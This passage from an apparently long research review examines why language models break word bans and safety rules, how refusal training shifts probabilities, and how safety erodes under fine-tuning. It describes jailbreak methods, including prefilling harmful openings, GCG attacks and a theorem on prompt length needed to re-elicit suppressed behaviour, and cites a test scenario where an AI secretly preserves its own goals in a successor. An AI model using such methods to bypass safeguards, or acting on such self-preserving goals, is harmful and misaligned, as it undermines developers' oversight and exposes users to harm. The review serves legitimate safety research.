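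The rebound was also short-lived. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and distractor type, it fell to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of text lengths. Unlike the other models, GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound. Its rebound averaged 10.7 bits less than that of Bloom-560M, a much smaller model (each bit is a doubling of probability). Mann and colleagues suspect that the cause is its training on a larger share of synthetic data, or its architecture.

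They also switched off Llama 3 8B's attention heads (the separate units that make up the attention part of each layer) one at a time. Early layers tended to suppress the forbidden word, and a few heads in layers 12 to 17 of 32 did most to bring it back. The divergence Rana found comes much later, in the last six of 28 layers, and involves feed-forward networks. Both accounts could be right, since they concern different models and switching off attention heads can't measure what feed-forward networks contribute. But no one has yet identified a layer where bans generally fail.

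A second study of the white bear effect supports a weaker claim. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect 17 concepts, including knives and self-harm, from the internal activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the prompt banned a concept, it was much easier to detect than when the prompt didn't mention it, but generally harder than when the prompt asked for it. The model still represents the banned concept, and may well need to in order to avoid it.

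Ramnauth and Scassellati also report that direct bans reduced explicit mentions to zero, but they removed answers that named the concept before analysing the banned condition, so this figure doesn't measure compliance. Of 408 answers, 375 remained. If all 33 missing answers were violations, the true rate of explicit mentions would be about 8%, against 10% when the prompt neither requested nor banned the concept. In that case the bans barely reduced mentions, though the models seldom used these words even without a ban.

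The remaining answers were slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept than answers to a prompt without a ban. They were even closer to that concept when the prompt instead banned something unrelated, such as flowers, so naming the concept is a poor explanation for the shift.

### Other models and other tasks

No one seems to have published a repetition of Rana's experiment on a second model. The nearest equivalent is *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), in which Yoon, Lim and colleagues asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the ordinary form of a question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated form in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Larger models in the Gemma 3 family repeated the answer less often, with the rate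 falling from 61% at 4 billion parameters to 37% at 27 billion.

In the six open models, repetition became more common as the model's confidence in its original answer rose. Yoon and colleagues measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which is close to Rana's P0. So the basic relationship appears in several model families and with a different kind of prompt.

Their analysis of Gemma 3 12B's internals also resembles Rana's. In one attention head, the share of attention on the words that point to the original answer (such as "Spain") fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model handled the "not" correctly. When the model failed, the share fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. The mechanism for avoiding the answer was therefore still active in the failures, but weaker.

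Under negation, models tend to fall back on a default replacement, such as "Paris" for capitals. Yoon and colleagues found that a rule is less likely to hold when the original answer is already that default, which P0 doesn't account for. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 53.2% of the time when the original answer was not its default replacement, and 34.2% of the time when it was.

The high failure rates don't carry over to bans, however. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question with countless right answers, and a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a typo. An explicit instruction not to say "Madrid" is much less ambiguous.

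The party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain related words, is a closer match to Rana's ban. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models describe the words on 194 Italian game cards in up to 30 words each. The first prompt didn't mention the forbidden words, and the second told the models to avoid them. The researchers ran gpt-oss-20b with and without the reasoning step in which it works through the task before answering.

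| Model | Used a forbidden word, no ban | Used a forbidden word, with ban | Broke any rule, no ban | Broke any rule, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.1% | 2.6% | 66.0% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | 55.2% | 16.0% | 75.3% | 27.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | 45.9% | 1.0% | 66.0% | 2.6% |

The last two columns also count words with the same root as a forbidden word, and descriptions that gave away the answer.

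Gemma and gpt-oss-20b without reasoning had similar unconstrained rates, 52.1% and 55.2%. Under the ban, Gemma used a forbidden word on five cards (2.6%) and gpt-oss-20b on 31, about six times as many. The samples are small, but that difference is too large to attribute to chance. Rana's curve, applied crudely to the unconstrained rates, would predict violations in roughly a fifth of descriptions for both models, which is close for gpt-oss-20b but far too high for Gemma. A curve fitted to one model evidently can't be reused for another without checking.

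Reasoning mattered more than anything P0 could have revealed. Turning it on cut gpt-oss-20b's use of forbidden words under the ban from 16.0% to 1.0%. However, Candussio and colleagues also turned on a setting that discourages repetition in the reasoning runs only, and this alone may have made the forbidden words less likely, since they appeared in the prompt. Even so, Rana's result comes from a model that answers immediately, and many current models reason first.

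Candussio and colleagues also tried a hard block, which sets the probability of forbidden words to zero while the model writes. Verbatim violations fell to zero for Gemma and for gpt-oss-20b without reasoning, however often the words had appeared before. But the simpler version of the block removed an average of 469 tokens per card from the vocabulary, and 2,171 on one card whose forbidden phrase contained the Italian for "for" and "the". Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b also gave away the answer on 17.5% of cards, up from 3.1% with the instruction alone. The difficulty of a block like this depends on how much the forbidden words overlap with words the model legitimately needs, which P0 doesn't measure.

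In programming, *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models followed more than 99% of instructions that matched their usual way of writing code. Compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for instructions that went against it. This effect is in the same direction as Rana's but much smaller than the gap between 5.4% and 43.9%. The paper also suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", which would fit the idea that models do better when they have a replacement ready.

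### From forbidden words to safety rules

Real content policies are more complex than "do not mention X", as Mann and colleagues note. There is less evidence on prohibited actions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a 2026 audit by Elkins and Chun in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the wording contained a simple negation and 100% when it contained a compound negation. This suggests that negation can confuse models in ethical questions too, but the evidence concerns what models endorse and includes no unconstrained rate to compare with the failures.

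Rana's task may overstate how often a safety rule would fail. A model that has to name the capital of France without saying "Paris" has no good answer left, so it can obey only by being wrong or evasive. If it is asked for ransomware, it can refuse, which is a well-practised response. If failures depend partly on whether a replacement is available, as the results of Yoon and colleagues suggest, a safety rule could hold at a P0 where Rana's ban often fails.

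The curve is also harder to interpret because high-pressure prompts, where one answer dominates, have the fewest acceptable substitutes. Rana's data can't fully separate the effect of a strong pull towards the word from the effect of having few good alternatives. Separating them would require prompts with equal P0 but different numbers of good alternatives.

In other ways the experiment is too easy. Nobody was trying to get the forbidden word, whereas someone who wants ransomware can rephrase the request until the model complies. The rule also appeared beside a short question and applied to a single word, so the model never had to decide whether an answer fell under it. A model given a rule against a whole type of content in a long conversation can fail by misjudging what the rule covers, even if it has little tendency to break it.

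Finally, refusal training changes the model's probabilities directly, while an instruction only adds a sentence to the prompt to counteract them. Training might easily fix the model's response to a prompt on which an instruction fails, but Rana's experiment didn't test this because it included no training.

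## How much training must change to suppress an output

For one common kind of refusal training, a standard formula gives the probability each output would have if the training worked perfectly. It predicts that the more likely an output was before training, the harder it is to suppress.

In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, another program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Unchecked, this would push the model towards repeating its single best-scoring answer. Developers prevent that by subtracting a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), the training then maximises

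average reward − β × KL

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting one. To estimate it, one samples outputs from the trained model, takes the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each has become, and averages the results. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence, so with a large β, only a large gain in reward justifies departing from the starting model.

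### The shift in log-odds

At the optimum, each output's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues derive this formula for language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it to earlier control theory papers by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and proves it using little more than the fact that KL divergence is never negative. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check.

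Suppose every prohibited output scores −R and every other output scores 0. The odds of a violation are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the training multiplies them by exp(−R/β). The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, so it is 0 at 50%, negative below that and positive above. In logits, the multiplication becomes a subtraction:

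logit(P1) = logit(P0) − R/β

The table shows the R/β needed to reach a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 and the smallest KL divergence at which the output could disappear entirely.

| Starting rate (P0) | logit(P0) | R/β needed for 1 in 10,000 | Least KL for complete removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 9.2 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 13.8 | 4.6 |

An output that starts at 99% needs three times the penalty of one that starts at 1% to fall to 1 in 10,000. Each further tenfold reduction adds 2.3 to the penalty, whatever the starting rate. Reducing the 1% output to 1 in a million takes a penalty of 9.2, the same as reducing a 50% output to 1 in 10,000, so a strict target can matter as much as a high starting rate.

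A developer can set the penalty R as high as they like, but a larger penalty does more harm when the scoring program makes mistakes. If the program wrongly marks a harmless answer as prohibited, that answer becomes about 100 times less likely, relative to other harmless answers, at an R/β of 4.6, and about a million times less likely at 13.8. Suppressing a high-P0 output takes a larger penalty, so it should also suppress more permitted output for the same scoring errors.

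The KL column comes from the formula −ln(1 − P0). The smallest change that removes an output leaves all the others in their original proportions, which Korbak and colleagues illustrate with a chatbot that must never curse. Discarding every prohibited answer and sampling again would give the same result without training. With a P0 of 0.99, this takes 100 attempts on average, and the KL is ln(100), or about 4.6. Reducing the output to 1 in 10,000 requires nearly as much KL as removing it completely.

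By this measure, suppressing the 99% output requires over 450 times as much change as suppressing the 1% output, though the penalty is only three times as large. The difference is so large because suppressing an output the model nearly always produces means replacing almost all of its answers to that request, while suppressing one it rarely produces leaves the other answers almost unchanged.

### What the formula leaves out

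The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and using it on a category's average rate can give a badly wrong answer. For example, two prompts with P0 values of 0.01 and 0.99 average 0.5. A shift of 9.2 lowers them to about 0.0001% and 1%. Their new average is about 0.5%, roughly 50 times the 0.01% predicted from the average P0. Forecasting therefore requires knowing how rates vary across prompts, especially at the high end.

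Real rewards aren't uniform either. A full answer to a dangerous question may earn points for helpfulness, which cancel part of the penalty. The starting model has usually had some assistant training, so P0 in the formula is that model's rate, not the base model's.

Training may also stop well short of the optimum. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) shows that when training nudges a model's token scores, the violation rate p changes in proportion to p(1 − p). The same nudge moves the rate about 1/25 as much at 0.99 or 0.01 as at 0.5. The rate therefore falls slowly at first if P0 is high, and slowly once violations are rare, whatever P0 was. Reinforcement learning also has few violations to penalise when the rate is low, because it learns from the model's own answers. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, it sees on average one violation per 10,000 answers, regardless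 of P0.

Earlier experiments found that average reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during training. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain this either.

### A rough check against the instruction data

Rana's results allow a crude test of whether a single shift fits every starting rate, with the ban standing in for training. In the middle band, where P0 is around 0.5, the violation rate was 21.4%, which corresponds to a shift of 1.3. The table shows the violation rate this shift predicts from the midpoint of each band, and the shift that would have matched the observed rate.

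| Band of P0 | Predicted violations | Observed violations | Shift that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 3% | 5% | 0.7 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 10% | 14% | 1.0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 21% (fitted) | 21% | 1.3 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 39% | 22% | 2.1 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 71% | 44% | 2.4 |

A constant shift clearly doesn't fit. The ban caused a larger downward shift for words the model strongly favoured, so violations rose with P0 much less steeply than the formula predicts. Using more accurate values than the band midpoints would probably make the mismatch worse. In the top band, the word's average probability without the ban was about 0.93, for which the formula predicts a violation rate of nearly 80%.

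The check has other weaknesses. Suppression varied so widely within the top band that even a separate shift for each band describes few individual prompts. Rana also sampled only from the most likely next tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, so the observed rates aren't exactly P1.

This is evidence against using the formula to forecast how well instructions work. It is weak evidence about training, because a model that reads an instruction isn't maximising a reward against a KL penalty. The ranking of the bands does agree with the formula, but testing the size of the shift would require rates from the same model before and after training.

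### Can a prompt bring the output back?

The formula never reduces a probability to zero, however large the penalty. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain conditions, this remaining probability means some prompt will make the model misbehave again.

They assume that every sentence has a true score for the behaviour in question, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They measure a model's behaviour by the average score of the next sentence it writes.

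The analysis then treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved. The bad source's weight, α, is the chance that a text written without a prompt comes from it. This source must stay bad whatever the prompt, meaning that its average score is no higher than some negative number γ.

The last premise is that the two sources stay distinguishable. However much text the bad source has already produced, its next sentence must differ from what the good source would write by a KL divergence of more than some fixed amount, d. (Wolf and colleagues write this as β, but it has nothing to do with the β in reward training.)

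If all this holds, an attacker can reverse the logit shift. Each sentence typical of the bad source raises the log-odds that the model continues as the bad source by about d on average, and enough sentences outweigh any α above zero. To bring the model's average score below γ + ε, where ε is a margin as small as the attacker likes, a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/d) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

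With α at 1 in 10,000, d at 5 and ε at 0.1, this gives 2.6, so the attacker needs three sentences. If training makes the bad source another 10,000 times rarer, the attacker needs five.

Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B Chat with agreeableness as the behaviour. They estimated that about three sentences should be enough to make the model disagreeable, and it did change at around that length. A standard system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

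The paper's abstract applies the result to any behaviour with a "finite probability", but the proof also requires the model to contain a source of bad answers that stays bad after every possible prompt. A model that breaks a rule once in 10,000 answers through a random slip needn't contain such a source. The researchers say it is an open question whether real models divide into sources in this way.

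The theorem also proves that a prompt exists, but not that an attacker could find it. The proof takes the prompt from the bad source, which nobody can extract from a real model. In their experiments, Wolf and colleagues instead took prompts from a copy of the model they had fine-tuned to behave badly. That worked, but they tested only agreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are much easier to express in a sentence than working malware. The guarantee covers only the next sentence, although they think it could extend to paragraphs.

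The theorem also does not cover output filters. The closest case it includes is a system that samples n answers and returns the best one, which adds only ln(n)/d sentences to the prompt. Unlike a filter, which can block every answer, that system always returns one.

The formula for prompt length suggests that a behaviour's rarity offers limited protection against a determined attacker. The required length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α but is inversely proportional to d, so a rare behaviour with a very distinctive style could be easier to bring back than a common one without such a style. Wolf and colleagues estimated d to be about five times as large in the chat model as in its pretrained version. They conjecture that training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to elicit.

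### Refusals only a few words deep

In 2024, an attacker could often bypass a chat model's refusals just by writing the first words of its answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed this with 330 harmful requests in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. When they began chat models' answers with a few tokens of a harmful reply, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

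"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B by giving them the same harmful answers and measuring the KL divergence between the versions at each token. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, which means safety training had mostly changed how an answer begins.

Changing only how a response begins is enough to make a model look safe. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests, but only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made its responses begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had already learned during pretraining how to continue a refusal.

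Refusals would not be this shallow at the optimum of the reward formula. The same shift of R/β would apply after any opening, because the formula penalises every complete prohibited answer equally. If a harmful opening raised the starting rate to 0.99, a shift of 9.2 would still reduce it to about 1%. Real training falls short of this optimum because a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so there are almost no harmful continuations to penalise. Human-written examples don't help either, since people rarely write an answer that starts to comply and then refuses.

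Qi and colleagues made models more robust by training them on such answers. A later paper, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), describes training in stages that suppressed unsafe text well past the opening. Between tokens 20 and 100, the paper's measure of suppression averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 for the standard method. The models also resisted prewritten openings better.

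*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment before deciding how to reply. The effect of its safety training peaks around that decision instead of at the first word. Overwriting the decision still made replies safer or less safe, so an attacker who could do that could still weaken the model's safety.

Models' internal activations may also contain more information about harm than their answers show. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), these activations distinguish harmful answers more clearly as the answer gets longer, if they are read at an inserted marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes shallow refusals to models' tendency to generate text consistent with what they have already written, and suggests that this creates weaknesses beyond the opening words. In Princeton University's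 *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, calls deeper alignment necessary but not sufficient.

A constrained rate measured on ordinary requests can't show whether suppression continues once the model has begun a prohibited answer. Two categories could both have a P1 of 1 in 10,000, but after a harmful opening the model might stop in one category and continue in the other. A developer can check this by measuring the rate again with the first 10 or 20 tokens of a prohibited answer already in place.

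### Reversion after further training

Further training can quickly undo suppression. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six weight updates.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute this kind of fragility to differences in the amount of data behind each behaviour. They compare a model to two springs in series, a stiff one for pretraining and a weak one for safety training, so any pull stretches the weak one more. They prove that adding a small new dataset worsens the model's fit to the safety data faster than its fit to the pretraining data, roughly by the ratio of the two datasets' sizes, which is often several orders of magnitude. However, the proof assumes the model learns from all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another.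 It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

In one experiment, three snapshots of a model were saved during fine-tuning, and each was trained to imitate the others. Imitating an earlier snapshot gave a lower training loss than imitating a later one in all 27 comparisons, though in one case the losses were as close as 0.1719 and 0.1721. The evidence is weaker than the count suggests, because text from an earlier snapshot may simply be easier to predict.

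The other main experiment is more convincing. Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. Starting out safer could explain the faster loss, but not why they ended up less safe. In similar tests, the initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

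If models do return towards their pretrained behaviour, the unconstrained rate is also a guess at where the violation rate will go when customers fine-tune the model. Ji and colleagues didn't compare types of content with different starting rates, so this is untested.

Huang and colleagues later found that reversion also occurred in the other direction. Models they had trained to misbehave returned to normal after only a few steps of training on harmless data. Models evidently revert towards whatever they did before, whether or not it was safe.

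The effects of safety training also lasted longer when the example answers were more varied. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed template to many styles. They then trained the models on either unsafe answers or ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Models trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when they started at the same safety rate. A developer who trains a model to give one stock refusal could therefore measure a low P1 that a customer's harmless fine-tuning would soon raise.

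Earlier training can have lasting effects that the violation rate doesn't show. In a three-stage experiment, Huang and colleagues trained models towards a behaviour, trained them away from it until they scored about the same as at the start, and then trained them towards it again. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. This held for both safe and unsafe behaviour, so a model can seem repaired but need very little training to become unsafe again. All of these experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. Huang and colleagues say it's unclear whether their theory holds at industrial scale.

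## Does a base model's rate predict its rate after training?

To test whether a base model's rate predicts its rate after training, researchers need to take several base models with different rates, post-train them identically, and measure each model's rate before and after. Released models aren't suitable because each company post-trains differently, so a difference between two finished models could come from pretraining or post-training. A few research groups have therefore pretrained their own small models, varying only part of the text.

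For a developer, the models' ranking by rate matters more than the exact figures. If the base model with the highest rate still has the highest rate after post-training, a developer can use an early measurement to decide where to put the effort. The ranking held in some of these experiments and reversed in others.

### Eleven models with the same post-training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each and varied what the text contained about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For a filtered model, they removed documents that matched a list of AI-related terms, about 9% of the pretraining data, and replaced them with more of the remaining text. For other models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI facing a high-stakes decision behaves either badly or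 well.

The test has 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions, one of which is misaligned. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developer's goals or secretly preserve its own. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned action. Picking the misaligned action is an unwanted behaviour whose rate can be measured before and after training, though it isn't prohibited content like ransomware.

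All the models then received the same post-training. They learned first from 2.15 million example conversations, then from 270,000 pairs of answers through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. About 150,000 of the conversations and 26,000 of the pairs were about safety.

The table gives the rates on the 2,671 questions the synthetic documents covered. The plain system prompt was "You are an AI assistant", which is close to the wording the base models saw. The other prompt described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless. "Late" means that the synthetic documents appeared only in the last 9% of pretraining, and "last" means that they appeared in a short extra stage at the end.

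| Pretraining text | Base model | After training, plain prompt | After training, "harmless" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Unfiltered, bad examples throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Unfiltered, bad examples late | 67.2% | 46.8% | 42.3% |
| Unfiltered, bad examples last | 73.5% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Unfiltered, good examples throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
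| Unfiltered, good examples late | 6.0% | 20.2% | 13.8% |
| Unfiltered, good examples last | 0.9% | 14.4% | 9.4% |
| Filtered, good examples throughout | 4.2% | 10.6% | 7.3% |
| Filtered, good examples late | 2.3% | 17.5% | 12.6% |
| Filtered, good examples last | 2.8% | 14.5% | 12.4% |

Large differences between base models mostly remained after training. The unfiltered model started at 45% and the model with good examples throughout started at 9%. After training, with the "harmless" prompt, they were at 34% and 9%. A straight line fitted to the first and last columns (9% plus 0.45 times the base rate) accounts for nearly 90% of the variation between the eleven models.

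That figure overstates how well the base rate predicts the rate after training, because the researchers deliberately built models with extreme rates. Among the six models that read good examples, the base rate did not predict the final rate. The model with the highest base rate, 9.2%, ended with the second-lowest rate, and the two that started at 2.3% and 2.8% both ended above 12%.

The same training also affected the models differently. Under the reward formula, the same penalty would lower every model's log-odds by the same amount, but with the plain prompt, the change ranged from a fall of 1.1 to a rise of 2.9. The formula works badly for these rates because they are averages over many questions, but averaging can't turn a fall on every question into an overall rise.

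Tice and colleagues attribute the rises to a mismatch between the training data and the test. The safety examples mostly covered toxic language and dangerous requests, whereas the test covered deception and seeking power. Post-training that isn't aimed at a behaviour may move every model towards some middling rate. It lowered the unfiltered model's rate only from 44.7% to 41.0% with the plain prompt. Most of the further fall to 33.5% came from the system prompt's wording.

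On a personality questionnaire, by contrast, post-training removed most of the differences between the models in traits such as narcissism. How much of a base model's tendency persists therefore depends on the tendency.

### A base model that changed places

The model with bad examples throughout pretraining doesn't fit the pattern. Its rate as a base model was 51%, higher than the unfiltered model's 45%, but after training its rate was 21%, below the unfiltered model's 34%. Tice and colleagues found this reversal with every system prompt they tried.

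The base rate was even less useful for forecasting on the 1,503 questions that the synthetic documents didn't cover. The two base models had almost the same rate on these questions, 40.1% and 39.6%. After identical post-training and with the "harmless" prompt, the rate was 14.5% for the model trained on bad examples and 31.3% for the other. More precise measurements of the base rates could not have predicted that gap.

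Models that saw the bad examples late or last had the highest rates both before and after training. Early exposure may make a behaviour easier to remove, and late exposure may make it more likely to persist. But the late models also read only about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target, but they don't test this. They found that this model's misalignment rate fell sharply soon after the late stage of pretraining began, although the share of bad examples in its text hadn't changed. They have no clear explanation for the drop.

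The researchers trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The published error margins cover eight ways of wording the questions but don't measure how much results would vary between training runs. The post-training also left out reinforcement learning, which large developers use heavily.

### When safety data enters pretraining

A second set of experiments gives more support to the forecast. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They added safety data from the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never. The safety data consisted of harmful web text rewritten to explain the dangers, and dialogues in which an assistant refuses. Until they added this data, they trained each model only on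 text classed as safe.

Sam and colleagues found that the base models that received the safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. The pattern was similar after they gave all the models the same instruction tuning, which included refusals. They tested the base models on completing harmful prompts and the tuned models on four sets of harmful requests, so the models' order can be compared between the stages, but their rates can't.

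But the order depended on how the researchers generated the answers. For some models, they had inserted a special marker into harmful pretraining text. A method called SafeBeam tracks ten possible continuations of an answer and discards the half that the model predicts are most likely to be followed by the marker. With SafeBeam, the models that received the safety data from the start were the safest, again both before and after instruction tuning.

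A developer who wants to use a base model's rate as a forecast should generate text the way the product will, because the measurement would favour one pretraining recipe with ordinary sampling and another with SafeBeam.

Models that started on safety data earlier also trained on more of it, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from the effect of quantity. But quantity alone can't explain the results for ordinary sampling, because the model trained on the most safety data wasn't the safest.

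### Toxic data that made toxicity easier to remove

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the order reversed under every safeguard tested. The researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the training data, and they trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

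They then had the models continue 3,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts (Gehman et al.) and scored the results with Perspective API. The scores are average toxicity ratings from 0 to 100, not violation rates. The table compares the clean model with the one whose pretraining data was 10% toxic. The loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so a higher loss means the safeguard did more damage to the model's general ability.

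| Safeguard | Clean model, toxicity | Clean model, loss | 10% toxic data, toxicity | 10% toxic data, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 2.60 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 31.0 | 2.62 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Supervised finetuning | 28.0 | 2.68 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 29.7 | 2.71 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 2.63 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 20.4 | 2.72 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
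| Strong steering | 13.3 | 2.88 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The model with toxic data was much more toxic than the other model before DPO (46 against 31) but much less toxic after it (13 against 30). Ranking the two base models by their unconstrained toxicity would therefore have wrongly predicted which one would be more toxic after DPO.

The size of the reversal varied with the method. The gap was only about two points after supervised finetuning but 17 points after DPO. An instruction to avoid toxic content barely changed the clean model's toxicity but nearly halved the other model's.

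Toxicity after DPO fell as the share of toxic data rose to 10%, then increased with larger shares. It was 29.7 with no toxic data, 19.9 with 5%, 13.0 with 10%, 13.2 with 15% and 16.0 with 20%. Li and colleagues consider 10% the best share for a model this small, and say developers would have to find the right amount for their own models by experiment.

Steering changes the model's behaviour while it writes. The researchers look for a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to toxicity, then push the activations of 30 attention heads away from it. A harder push removes more toxicity but also does more damage to the model. Strong steering raised the loss of the model trained with toxic data from 2.62 to 3.23, which means the geometric average of the probability it gave to the correct next token fell to a little over half its earlier value.

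Comparing the two models at the same steering strength exaggerates the benefit of toxic data, because steering raised the loss of the model trained with it more. At a similar loss, medium steering of that model (toxicity 14.3, loss 2.85) was no better than strong steering of the clean model (13.3, loss 2.88). With weaker steering, the model with toxic data had an advantage, reaching a toxicity of about 20 at a loss of 2.65, compared with 2.72 for the clean model. On ToxiGen, a second set of prompts about minority groups, the model with toxic data did clearly better at every comparable loss.

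Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, an algorithm that uses a model's internals to search for text that makes the model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests against the clean model and 82% against the model trained with toxic data. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% and 38.5%, respectively. That 15-request difference could be chance, so the evidence that toxic pretraining data protects against attackers is much weaker than the evidence that it helps with ordinary prompts.

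### Does a clearer representation explain the reversal?

Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so later training can suppress it without disturbing much else. A model represents far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If toxicity is rare in the training text, its direction may lie close to that of some harmless concept, and suppressing one would also suppress the other to some degree.

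They measured this overlap in a toy model as the largest cosine similarity, ignoring the sign, between one concept's direction and any other's. It is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it coincides with another. With N concepts in M dimensions, the directions can't all stay apart, and the largest overlap must be at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

The toy model had 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, so the minimum possible overlap was 0.43. The actual overlap was typically about 0.8. A concept that was rare in the training data overlapped more with the others, but its overlap fell to about the average as the researchers added examples of it.

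The evidence from the larger models is less direct. Li and colleagues trained probes to recognise toxic text from the activations of each attention head. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% toxic data than in the clean one, but the difference is statistically clear. The model with toxic data also had more heads whose probes were especially accurate. This matters because steering acts on the best heads.

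A clearer representation can't be the whole explanation. The models got steadily better at detecting toxicity as the toxic share of their data grew, but steering and DPO worked best when that share was around 10% or 15% and got worse above that. The toxic text also came from a single forum with a distinctive style, and the experiments don't rule out the possibility that the model learned to produce abuse only in text that looks like a forum post and that later training moved it away from that whole style.

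The results of Sam and colleagues also complicate the explanation. They too trained probes, and found that the models given safety data from the start separated safe from harmful text most cleanly. Those models were the safest with SafeBeam, which relies on the model's ability to recognise harmful text, but not under ordinary sampling. A clear internal distinction between safe and harmful text may therefore help mainly when the safeguard uses it.

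To settle the question, an experiment would have to change how distinctly a model represents toxicity, keep its training data and base rate the same, and then apply identical post-training. None of these experiments did that.

### A preference that base models don't have

A base model's rate is also useless as a forecast if every base model has the same rate and the differences appear only in post-training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) gives an example. In the prompt, a user offers the model two tasks, one harmless and one harmful, and says a coin flip will decide between them. The message stops just before the result, and the model predicts the next word. With a fair coin, "heads" and "tails" should be equally likely.

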